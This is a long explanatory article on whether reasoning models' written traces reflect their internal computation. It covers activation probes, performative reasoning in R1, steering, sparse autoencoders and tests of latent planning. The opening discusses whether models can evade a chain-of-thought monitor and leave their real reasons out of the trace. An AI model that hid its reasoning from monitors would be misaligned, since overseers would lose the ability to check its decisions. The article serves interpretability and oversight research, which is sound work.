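Another reply to the sceptics is that models have to rely on their traces when a task is hard enough. Barez and colleagues accept that traces may be more faithful on such tasks, because the model needs the written steps to solve them. Xin cites a 2025 paper in which Scott Emmons and colleagues argue that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need the trace to complete the task. The box-swap results and the trend in Gemma and Llama are both consistent with this.

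FACE-Eval is consistent with this. Gema and colleagues note that tailoring an answer to a preference may take little step-by-step reasoning, so a model can use its trace as an optional report. The same model might therefore write out a long calculation because it needs the steps, but leave out why it took one side of an argument.

This could make planning harder to audit than execution. A calculation with dozens of dependent steps probably has to appear in the trace, where someone can check it. Choosing a method may take only a forward pass or two, and the trace need not record what prompted the choice. A better test would use a problem that the model can't solve without writing out its work, and add a cue about which method to use. Researchers could then check separately whether the trace included the reason for choosing the method and whether the answer depended on the steps that followed.

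## Reading the model's answer from its activations before it is written

Editing a trace can show whether the answer depends on the text, but not when the model first had the answer. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the answer in its activations, which they can record at every token, even where the trace doesn't mention an answer.

### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. Training a probe leaves the model itself unchanged. Suppose researchers want to predict whether a model will answer yes or no. They run it on many questions, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and label each recording with the answer the model eventually gave. The simplest probe then calculates

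p(yes) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of recorded numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ, the function from the item response models, turns any number into a probability. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −0.5, the total is 2 and the probability of a yes is 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to make the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. This classifier is called a linear probe because it only adds up weighted activations, so it has little ability to compute the answer itself.

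Researchers then test the probe on new questions. All the recordings from one question have to go into either the training data or the test data. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that some earlier results on the same model were too high because related examples were in both sets.

### Why one token is not enough

*Reasoning Theater*, a paper from Goodfire AI and Harvard University presented at ICML 2026, tested probes on R1-0528, the updated R1 with 671 billion parameters. From any point in R1's trace, the probes had to predict which of four options it would finally choose on a multiple-choice question. A linear probe that read one token at a time was right only 31.9% of the time on average, compared with about 28% by chance. It did better only towards the very end of a trace.

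A likely reason is that R1 doesn't keep its answer in the activations of every token. At a comma, or halfway through a multiplication, the activations mainly help predict the next few words. Information about the answer may be present at only a few tokens, and their positions may differ from trace to trace.

An attention probe handles this by using all the tokens so far. It learns a list of numbers, q, that gives each token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and classifies the weighted average of the activations. In its basic form, token i gets the weight

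a_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

If three tokens score 0, 0 and 3, the third gets 91% of the weight. A few informative tokens can therefore outweigh many uninformative ones. The team trained the probe on traces cut off at random points so that it would work on traces of any length. Its average accuracy was 88.0%.

As a control, the researchers trained another attention probe on randomly assigned answers, and it scored 28.2%. They conclude that their main probe reads information already in R1's activations instead of doing extra computation. The control doesn't quite show this, because no classifier, however powerful, could learn to predict random answers to new questions. Better evidence is that R1 could often give its final answer early when the researchers made it stop and choose.

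### Easy and hard questions

At each point in a trace, the study compared predictions of the final choice from the attention probe, forced answering and a text reader. The text reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the question and the trace so far and could reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour an option. The study repeated all of this with gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers trained the probes only on questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge test that covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. They then tested the probes on 528 other MMLU-Redux questions and on 157 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

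On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. The researchers call this performative reasoning, meaning text that reads as deliberation although the model's answer can already be decoded from its activations. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

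On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 considered the choices. At step 38, R1 brought up a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the written answer and the probe's prediction changed.

The team summarised the pattern with a performativity rate. They divided each trace into twentieths, measured how fast the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose in each part, and averaged the difference. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over a trace and the text reader's rises from 35% to 95%. The gains are 0.15 and 0.60, so the performativity rate is 0.45. If both gain accuracy equally fast, the rate is zero.

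| Model and questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1-0528, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the contrast between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond is very large. Forced answering, which needs no training, gives the same contrast, so a probe trained on MMLU-Redux working badly on GPQA-Diamond is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate on the hard questions is about half the rate on the easy ones, so "hard questions get genuine reasoning" is a fair summary for R1 but only a rough one for gpt-oss.

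The rate also doesn't reflect a constant gap. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the text reader from beginning to end, the rate would be zero. The size of the gap depends partly on the text reader's instructions, which were to reply "N/A" when in doubt. A reader more willing to guess would probably have caught up sooner. The instructions were the same for both sets of questions, so the difference between the two sets is more trustworthy than any single figure.

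Scalena and colleagues looked for the step at which a model commits to its answer and found that it depended more on the model family than on difficulty. Google's Gemma 4 often settled on its answer after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b only after 43–68%. Their finding may differ from the MMLU-Redux result because they dropped every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and such questions made the reasoning on MMLU-Redux look so performative.

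They also tested whether the text after the commitment point still mattered. In traces from gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after that point. When they kept only the text up to that point and changed 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. The comparison is uneven because the model still had the unaltered early reasoning in the first case. The later text does have some effect, since changing half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers.

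### Smaller models

*Reasoning Theater* ran the same comparison on four R1 distillations, using only MMLU-Redux because GPQA-Diamond was too hard for the small models. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over the whole trace, was 55.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64.5% for 7 billion, 71.8% for 14 billion and 73.4% for 32 billion, compared with 88.0% for R1. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

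The researchers attribute this to larger models recalling more answers outright and so needing less reasoning for the same question. This fits the difference between the two sets of questions, since a question that is easy for R1 can be hard for a small model. But the models also differ in training, since the distillations learned by imitating R1's outputs, whereas R1 went through reinforcement learning. The probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also worked at some layers and failed at others, which the team thinks may be a training problem, so those two figures could be too low.

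### Does "wait" mean that something changed?

If R1 often has its answer before it starts writing, the doubt it expresses in its traces might not reflect real uncertainty. The researchers had Gemini mark three kinds of turning point in the traces: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then selected the traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 traces met this criterion.

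Turning points made up 2.0% of the steps in those confident traces and 4.5% of the steps in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. So R1 does express doubt more often when its activations are less settled. But the abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief seems too strong for a ratio of about two to one. A confident 100-step R1 trace would still contain two turning points on average.

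This result is about whole responses. The team also checked whether turning points tended to come within ten steps of a jump of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's top prediction. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, turning points sometimes seemed to come before the jumps instead, and changing the window or the threshold altered the results considerably. A "Wait" in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model's internal answer changed at that moment.

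### Stopping when the probe is confident

A probe takes little compute to run while the model is writing, so it can also be used to decide when the model should stop writing, which is called early exit. This works only if the probe is well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The R1 probe was close to well calibrated on both sets of questions.

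The paper's main result is that early exit saves up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The results for R1 depend on the confidence threshold. On MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Many of the written steps were evidently unnecessary for choosing the option, but some were needed, since stopping early lost some accuracy.

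### An answer is not a plan

The probe in this study predicts whether the model will answer A, B, C or D, but not how it will reach that answer. In the round-table problem, a probe might detect early that R1 would answer 720, but not whether R1 would treat the three friends as a block or fix Pierre's seat. Early detection would show only that some of the later text wasn't needed to reach 720.

Nor does the absence of an early answer mean that there is no plan, as the digit-counting task showed.

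The method is also least informative on questions that require the most planning. The probe was far ahead of the text reader when R1 only had to recall what a term means, which takes hardly any planning. On questions that needed several steps, its lead was much smaller, and both became more accurate gradually as R1 wrote. Scalena and colleagues get a little closer to the process by training probes to distinguish three stages: no answer yet, a provisional answer and the final answer. These probes work for open-ended questions and can show that a model considered and dropped a candidate answer, but not how the model arrived at it.

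### What else a probe might be reading

Just before a model writes a word, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it, so a probe that seems to detect a decision may only be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two by using the same tokens to train one probe to predict the final answer and another to predict the next candidate the model would mention.

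In a synthetic logic task, probes were tested on Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before the model named a wrong candidate. The probe for the next candidate mentioned was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. The final answer became readable only shortly before the model first wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before that point, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

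That experiment had reasoning mode off. When the team tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, using MMLU questions and an attention probe over the whole trace, the result reversed. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, and could be read before the trace mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was not simply detecting the correct answer. This supports the approach of *Reasoning Theater*, which used the same kind of probe and questions. Too much changed between the two experiments to tell what caused the reversal.

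Han and colleagues also tried to find early answers in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and failed. A quarter of the way through the trace, their probe was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. But the probe was given only 64 tokens at a time, so its failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

The text may also contain more than an ordinary reader notices. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter "looped" model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The aim was to predict from the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether the model would get a logic question right, using only responses that hadn't stated an answer by then. A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.758, where 0.5 is chance. DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the same prediction task, did as well from the visible text alone, with 0.770.

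That tie depended on how Kirin labelled the responses. Under a different rule for which stated answer counted, the text reader's score fell to 0.523, while the probe's stayed at 0.777. A second set of questions allowed a cleaner comparison because it paired a right and a wrong response to the same question. The probe scored the right response higher in 74% of the 73 pairs, and a simple word-frequency classifier did so in 75%.

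The comparison in *Reasoning Theater* was unequal because the probe had trained on R1's answers to thousands of questions, while Gemini had only a prompt. Some of the gap between them after R1 started writing may come from information in the text that a trained reader would have found. That can't explain the cases where the probe was confident before R1 had written anything.

### Decodable is not the same as used

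The standard objection to probes is that they can decode information the model never uses. Activations contain much information about the text so far, and a probe may find a pattern that correlates with the answer but plays no part in producing it. High accuracy on new questions doesn't rule this out.

Forced answering, which cuts R1's trace short and makes it answer immediately, partly addresses the objection. If R1 gives the same answer as it does after the full trace, the network can evidently use the information it has by that point. But this doesn't show that the same information determines the answer in an uninterrupted run, where R1 might work the answer out again in the text.

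To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. A common method, called steering, adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations:

h′ = h + α · w

The number α sets the strength of the added direction. Any large enough disturbance can disrupt a network, so a good experiment also tests an unrelated direction of the same size for comparison.

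*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studies five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, none of them reasoning models. On three of four yes-or-no tasks, probes could usually predict the model's answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9. Steering the activations along the probe's direction flipped many answers, generally more than steering along a random direction did. The written reasoning often changed to match the new answer. For example, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, in support of an answer it would not otherwise have given.

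Cox and colleagues got a different result with gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model they tried. On a task about spotting anachronisms, the probe again scored above 0.9, but steering had a negligible effect. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on the text they write. If so, this is a clear case of information that can be decoded from the activations but isn't used. But a failed intervention is as ambiguous as a failed probe, and their steering method may not work on this model.

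An intervention can show that a model uses certain activations, but the model may be using them to choose its next word rather than its final answer. When Han and colleagues replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's, Qwen3.5-4B named the other candidate 70% of the time. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

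In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested R1's distillations on a task that requires finding a path through a graph. They subtracted the direction in the activations that corresponds to the correct answer's token. This changed whether the answer was right in up to 38% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter distillation and 55% for the 32-billion one. The 55% is 11 of 20 cases, at the strength with the largest effect. A strength of 1 removes the direction, but 10, the highest they tried, pushes the activations nine times as far the opposite way. Such a large push close to the output could change the answer whether or not the model had determined it earlier.

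### Direct answers from a trace's activations

Researchers can also move activations from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason through questions from 25 tasks, and saved the activations at every token. Then they asked for a direct answer and replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt with one of the saved sets. 17% of the saved sets led to the right answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. An earlier paper, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), used the same technique on school maths problems.

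For each question, they averaged the sets that worked, subtracted half the average of those that didn't, and turned the prompt's activations to point in the resulting direction. They did this once, before the model wrote anything. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Ordinary written reasoning reached 69% for Llama and 77% for Qwen, and used about ten times as many tokens.

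These results don't show that the model had the answer before it reasoned, because Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the full written reasoning to get the activations and the correct answer to sort them. On a true-or-false question, the sorting may mostly pick out activations that favour the right option. Using a single direction for a whole task gave no improvement, and neither did trying to predict the direction from the prompt.

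The arithmetic results are more interesting because a lucky push towards one of two options can't explain them. The altered models still wrote out calculations, but short ones. Llama used 39 tokens on a school maths problem instead of 179. Changing one token's activations seems to have started the right calculation, which the model then carried out in text. That looks more like choosing an approach than storing an answer, although neither model was a reasoning model.

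### A decision closer to planning

Deciding whether to use a tool is closer to planning than choosing among four options is, because it is a decision about what to do next. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the models had written any reasoning, a linear probe could predict whether they would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks.

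Steering at the highest strength flipped between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the decision was pushed. Steering along an unrelated direction flipped none. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned in its trace that the user must want the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100.

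The reason stated in that example's trace is not what caused the decision. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote its trace and chose its action, so the experiment doesn't show that the decision was already fixed at the start. A more direct test would be to change the activations only before the first token of reasoning and then let the model continue without steering.

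## Looking for plans and reasoning behaviours inside the network

A probe can detect only what its trainers have labelled, such as the letter of the final answer. Nobody has a list of the plans that R1 might represent in its activations, so researchers also use methods that need no labels. These methods split the activations into features, which are directions in activation space that each tend to be active for one recognisable concept or behaviour. Researchers then work out what each feature means.

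### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a network's activations are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder describes the same activations with a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It is a small separate network with two halves. The encoder takes the activations h at one layer and token and calculates a strength z_i for each feature, with most strengths at zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild h by adding up the features' directions, d_i, in proportion to their strengths. Leaving aside a constant, the result is

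ĥ = Σ z_i · d_i

and training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ |z_i|

The first term measures how badly the copy matches the original. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size.

Suppose h is (3, 4) and every direction has length 1. Features pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild h exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) can also rebuild it exactly with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If activations like this one are common, training will tend to produce a single feature for them. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, with k often between 32 and 150.

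To name a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages on which it was most active and looks for what they have in common, so the name is an interpretation. The features themselves can also vary between autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, reports that two autoencoders with different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, although common and clear-cut features are more stable. A general feature can also be inactive where it should be active because a more specific one is active instead. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not respond to "short" if "short" has its own feature. So if a "planning" feature is inactive at some point in a trace, the model could still be planning.

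### Goodfire's autoencoders for R1

In 2025, Goodfire released two sparse autoencoders for full-size R1, the first to be made public, and described them in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. It trained one on R1's activations for general reasoning problems and the other on its activations for a large set of maths problems. File names in the accompanying model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, suggest that both use activations from layer 37 of R1's 61 layers. Since few outside researchers can run R1, Goodfire also published the passages that activate each feature most strongly.

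Some features matched behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking. Goodfire then steered R1 by strengthening single features while the model generated text. When the prompt asked for 1024 times 2, strengthening a feature for division changed the operation in the problem to division. Strengthening a feature for answering quickly shortened R1's reasoning about the meaning of life. Both interventions changed what R1 set out to do, which is closer to planning than to execution.

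Goodfire steers most models from the first token of the response, but steering R1 worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggests that R1 processes this stock opening as if it were part of the prompt. Tokens near the end of the opening also had exceptionally strong activations, which in other models usually appear at the start of a response.

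The other oddity appeared when Goodfire amplified a feature too strongly. Most models become fixated on the feature's topic and then incoherent. With some features, R1 instead returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent at higher strengths. Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly recognises that its activations are in a confused state and corrects course, much as it abandons a failing approach in its reasoning traces.

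Goodfire presents these as early observations that it had not studied systematically, and the post gives no success rates. They are still a good reason to doubt negative results from steering experiments on reasoning models. A researcher who steered R1 only from its first token, or only at high strength, would have concluded that these features do nothing. The failure to steer gpt-oss-20b's answers, described earlier, could have a similar cause.

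Other groups have built autoencoders for smaller models related to R1. OpenMOSS's *Llama Scope R1* (2025) provides a public set for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues use autoencoders to look for the features behind the human reasoning vocabulary that such models produce.

### Steering vectors for backtracking

Researchers who already know which behaviour they want to study can use a steering vector instead of an autoencoder. To compute it, they average the model's activations on passages that show the behaviour and subtract the average from passages that don't. They can then add the vector to the model's activations while it generates text.

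Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, did this for three R1 distillations with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models worked on 500 tasks written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o marked where each trace backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or recalled a fact. For each behaviour the team calculated

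u = (average activation where the behaviour occurs) − (average activation overall)

If the backtracking average were (3, 1) and the overall average (1, 2), u would be their difference, (2, −1). Adding it to activations of (0.5, 4) would give (2.5, 3). The team included the token just before each marked passage because the model may shift towards a behaviour before producing the first word of it. They also rescaled each vector to the typical size of the activations and chose the layer where they estimated that adding it would most affect the next token.

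On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing made these behaviours more common, and subtracting the vectors made them rarer. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking pointed partly in the same direction, which makes sense if a model often expresses doubt before backtracking.

This is good evidence that a simple direction in the activations affects how much backtracking the model writes. It is less clear whether that direction controls changes of plan. GPT-4o labelled the passages used to produce the vectors, and the experiment again measured the share of text given each label, so a vector that only made the model write "Wait, perhaps" more often would have scored well. The experiment also limited responses to 1,000 tokens, far shorter than the traces in which R1 goes back and forth between methods.

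### What reasoning models take from their base models

If backtracking corresponds to a direction in a reasoning model, that direction might have existed before the model learned to reason at length. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to make base models behave like the reasoning models built from them.

The researchers first trained an autoencoder for each reasoning model, with only 5 to 15 features, on the average activations of whole sentences. They treated each feature as a category of reasoning step and trained a steering vector in the base model for each category. They then combined the two models into a hybrid, in which the base model generates the text and the reasoning model processes it in parallel. When both models predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. When they disagree, the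 autoencoder identifies the kind of step the reasoning model is taking, and the system adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Three of the nine pairs share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Their results on a set of 500 competition maths problems were:

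| Reasoning model | How it learned to reason | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of R1 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 |

Across three benchmarks, the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning had an average recovery of 76%, with the system steering only about 5–12% of their tokens. The paper reports an average recovery of 11% for the four R1 distillations, although the twelve values in its results table average closer to 8%. In tests on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid perform worse than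 the base model.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while imitation also teaches it new kinds of step. "When" is close to planning and "how" is close to execution, so reinforcement learning would mainly improve planning. This match is loose because the hybrid decides what to do one token at a time and never has to commit to a method. It also follows a trained reasoning model whenever that model and the base model disagree, so the result doesn't show that the base model could plan by itself.

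The conclusion may not apply to R1, which wasn't in the study. R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone, but R1's training alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning, which makes QwQ-32B the nearest comparison. The researchers also accept that low recovery could mean their method failed to find suitable vectors, not that the base model lacked the steps.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a newer method that avoids preset categories. It learns a sparse approximation of how fine-tuning changed a model's internal computation.

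### When a representation counts as a plan

A model can habitually backtrack and check its work without having a plan. To look for unwritten plans, researchers need a rule for telling a plan from other information about later text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions, which match the forward and backward planning described earlier. An internal representation of a later word or concept must cause the model to produce that word or concept, and must also cause the model to write text that leads up to it.

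Their example of something that doesn't count as planning is "The capital of Texas is Austin". After reading "Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" anyway, so the early representation didn't affect the text before "Austin". A probe could still detect that representation. A probe could also predict the later outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though such counting requires no planning.

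To test for both conditions, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which processes each token's activations separately. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place, whereas a transcoder imitates what the MLP does to them. It reads the MLP's input, activates a few features and predicts the MLP's output:

z = f(W_enc · h_in + b_enc)

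ĥ_out = W_dec · z + b_dec

Training sets the W and b terms, and f leaves most features at zero. Because these features stand in for a step of the computation, researchers can calculate how much each one adds to features in later layers and to the scores of possible next tokens. These contributions form a circuit, a graph that runs from the words of the prompt through the features to the predicted token.

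### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", preceded by a finished example to show the format. The natural continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to take account of a word it hasn't yet written.

In Qwen-3-14B, the circuit for this prompt runs from the job description to features for "accountant", then to features that promote "an", and then to the output. To check the circuit, the researchers set the planning features to zero in sentences the model got right, and the probability of "an" fell. In sentences it got wrong, they multiplied the same features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

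Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a". The researchers think the model defaults to "a" and needs the planned word only to override that default.

A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, without an intermediate step. To test this, the team amplified the planning features again while holding all other features fixed. Most of the benefit disappeared, so much of the effect must pass through the features that promote "an".

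The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The 4-billion-parameter model did better, the 8-billion one did better still, and the 14-billion one recognised more than 80% of the cases that needed "an". The 4- and 8-billion models had far fewer active planning features when they failed than when they succeeded. Amplifying those features also improved their answers, which suggests that these two models have an early version of the same mechanism.

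A similar test used sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the verb depends on a number that comes after it. Some smaller models could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Results for Spanish articles were weaker.

### Couplets

"Accountant" comes straight after "an", so the plan covers only two words. Rhyming couplets can test planning over more words because a poet may choose the rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued with a line ending in "starving rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were active before the line began. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead, and the words before the ending changed too.

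Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed in about 60% of couplets, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. They found little planning in its circuits at the start of the second line. Towards the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model got the sound it had to match.

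The researchers then tried to change the rhyme in advance. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original sound and strengthened those for a different one. In the larger models, the couplet ended with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the first condition partly held.

To test the second condition, they took the line written under steering and the original line, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model finish them. If the steered line had been built to suit the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more often when finishing that line. It found the rhyme about equally often with both lines. The steering had changed the middle of the line, but not in a way that prepared for the ending.

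The models showed some signs of shorter plans. In a few couplets, the largest model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", before it began the phrase "in the night". When such features were used to steer ordinary stories, larger models wrote a whole phrase leading up to the word more often than smaller ones did. Planning several tokens ahead was still rare, even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

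These models are far smaller than R1, and planning tends to increase with model size. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that training may matter. In ordinary pretraining, a model that predicts "a" instead of "an" still gets the correct word as context for its next prediction, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, which may create more pressure to plan. R1 had a lot of this training, but nobody has run this experiment on it.

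### Other criteria, other answers

Nainani, Watts and colleagues use different criteria for planning. A sparse autoencoder feature must promote a particular later token, and weakening the feature early on must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. Gemma-2-2B answered the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." By these criteria, it did not plan that answer, because features promoting "habit" mattered only when the model reached that word.

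Their criteria are looser than Hanna and Ameisen's in one respect, since the words in between have to change but needn't lead up to the planned word. The changed couplets in Qwen-3 would satisfy that part. Taken literally, the criteria are also stricter in that they require a token in between, so "an accountant" can't count as planned when the model chooses "an".

Nainani and colleagues did find plans on programming problems. In one problem, Gemma had to sort pairs by their second element, written x[1] in Python. A feature for the "1" was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

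Another case comes closer to a choice of method. Gemma used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 to calculate the nth tetrahedral number. Suppressing features for the "2" made it switch to a recursive method that gave wrong results. However, the earliest of these features was active at the word "find" near the start of the prompt. If the prompt asked the model to find a tetrahedral number, the feature was active before the network had processed the word "tetrahedral". In that case, the feature could not have been a plan for this particular problem, and suppressing it may have disrupted something more general.

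Another approach is to measure how far ahead the activations contain information, without asking what the information is. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on artificial tasks and compressed their activations into a limited set of codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the code for the prompt, A, and the code for a later output, B:

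I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

The result is zero if knowing one code does not help predict the other. When the models wrote sentences in an invented grammar, the value fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens. It stayed high for later steps when they had to find a path through a network of points. On short paths, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

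The prompts offered two correct paths and a dead end. Even when the model took one correct path, its activations contained more information about the other correct path than about the dead end. The ratio between these amounts was 7.6 for short paths and 1.5 for long ones in the models with standard training. The models may keep an alternative in reserve, but the result is a correlation, and the researchers don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. They leave the study of reasoning models to future work.

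Xu and colleagues used probes to predict upcoming tokens from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model. The correct token was usually among the probes' five guesses for each of the next two tokens. On structured tasks, the probes could predict further ahead.

### From a few words to a whole trace

All the causal tests of latent planning here concern a word, a line of verse or a short piece of code. A trace from R1 can run to 6,000 tokens, and the model can reread all of it as it writes, so it does not have to hold a plan in its activations. Claude had to keep "rabbit" in its activations because it had not written its plan down. R1 can write "convert it to decimal" and look back at that sentence later. In the 66666 problem, it made that proposal in sentence 13 and gave the answer in sentence 41, and the plan could work without a feature for "19" in between.

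Some evidence suggests that reasoning models rely on the text in this way. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports research in which reasoning models used no more of their layers than their base models did. The improvement seemed to come from longer contexts rather than deeper computation per token.

A transcoder circuit is a poor fit for this kind of process because it explains a single next token and takes all the earlier text as given. For R1's answer to the round-table problem, the circuit might link 720 to "120 × 6" in the trace and stop there. Explaining why R1 wrote "120 × 6" would require another circuit, and explaining why it treated the friends as a block would require a third. Circuits also don't explain the random sampling that picked each token from R1's probabilities. Hanna and Ameisen needed a minute or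 two to compute a circuit for a short prompt in their 14-billion-parameter model. At that speed, computing a circuit for every token of a 6,000-token trace would take between 100 and 200 hours.

The graphs would also be too crowded. To save memory, the researchers kept at most 7,500 features per circuit. That is more than enough for a dozen words, but near the end of a 6,000-token trace it would leave little more than one feature per token on average.

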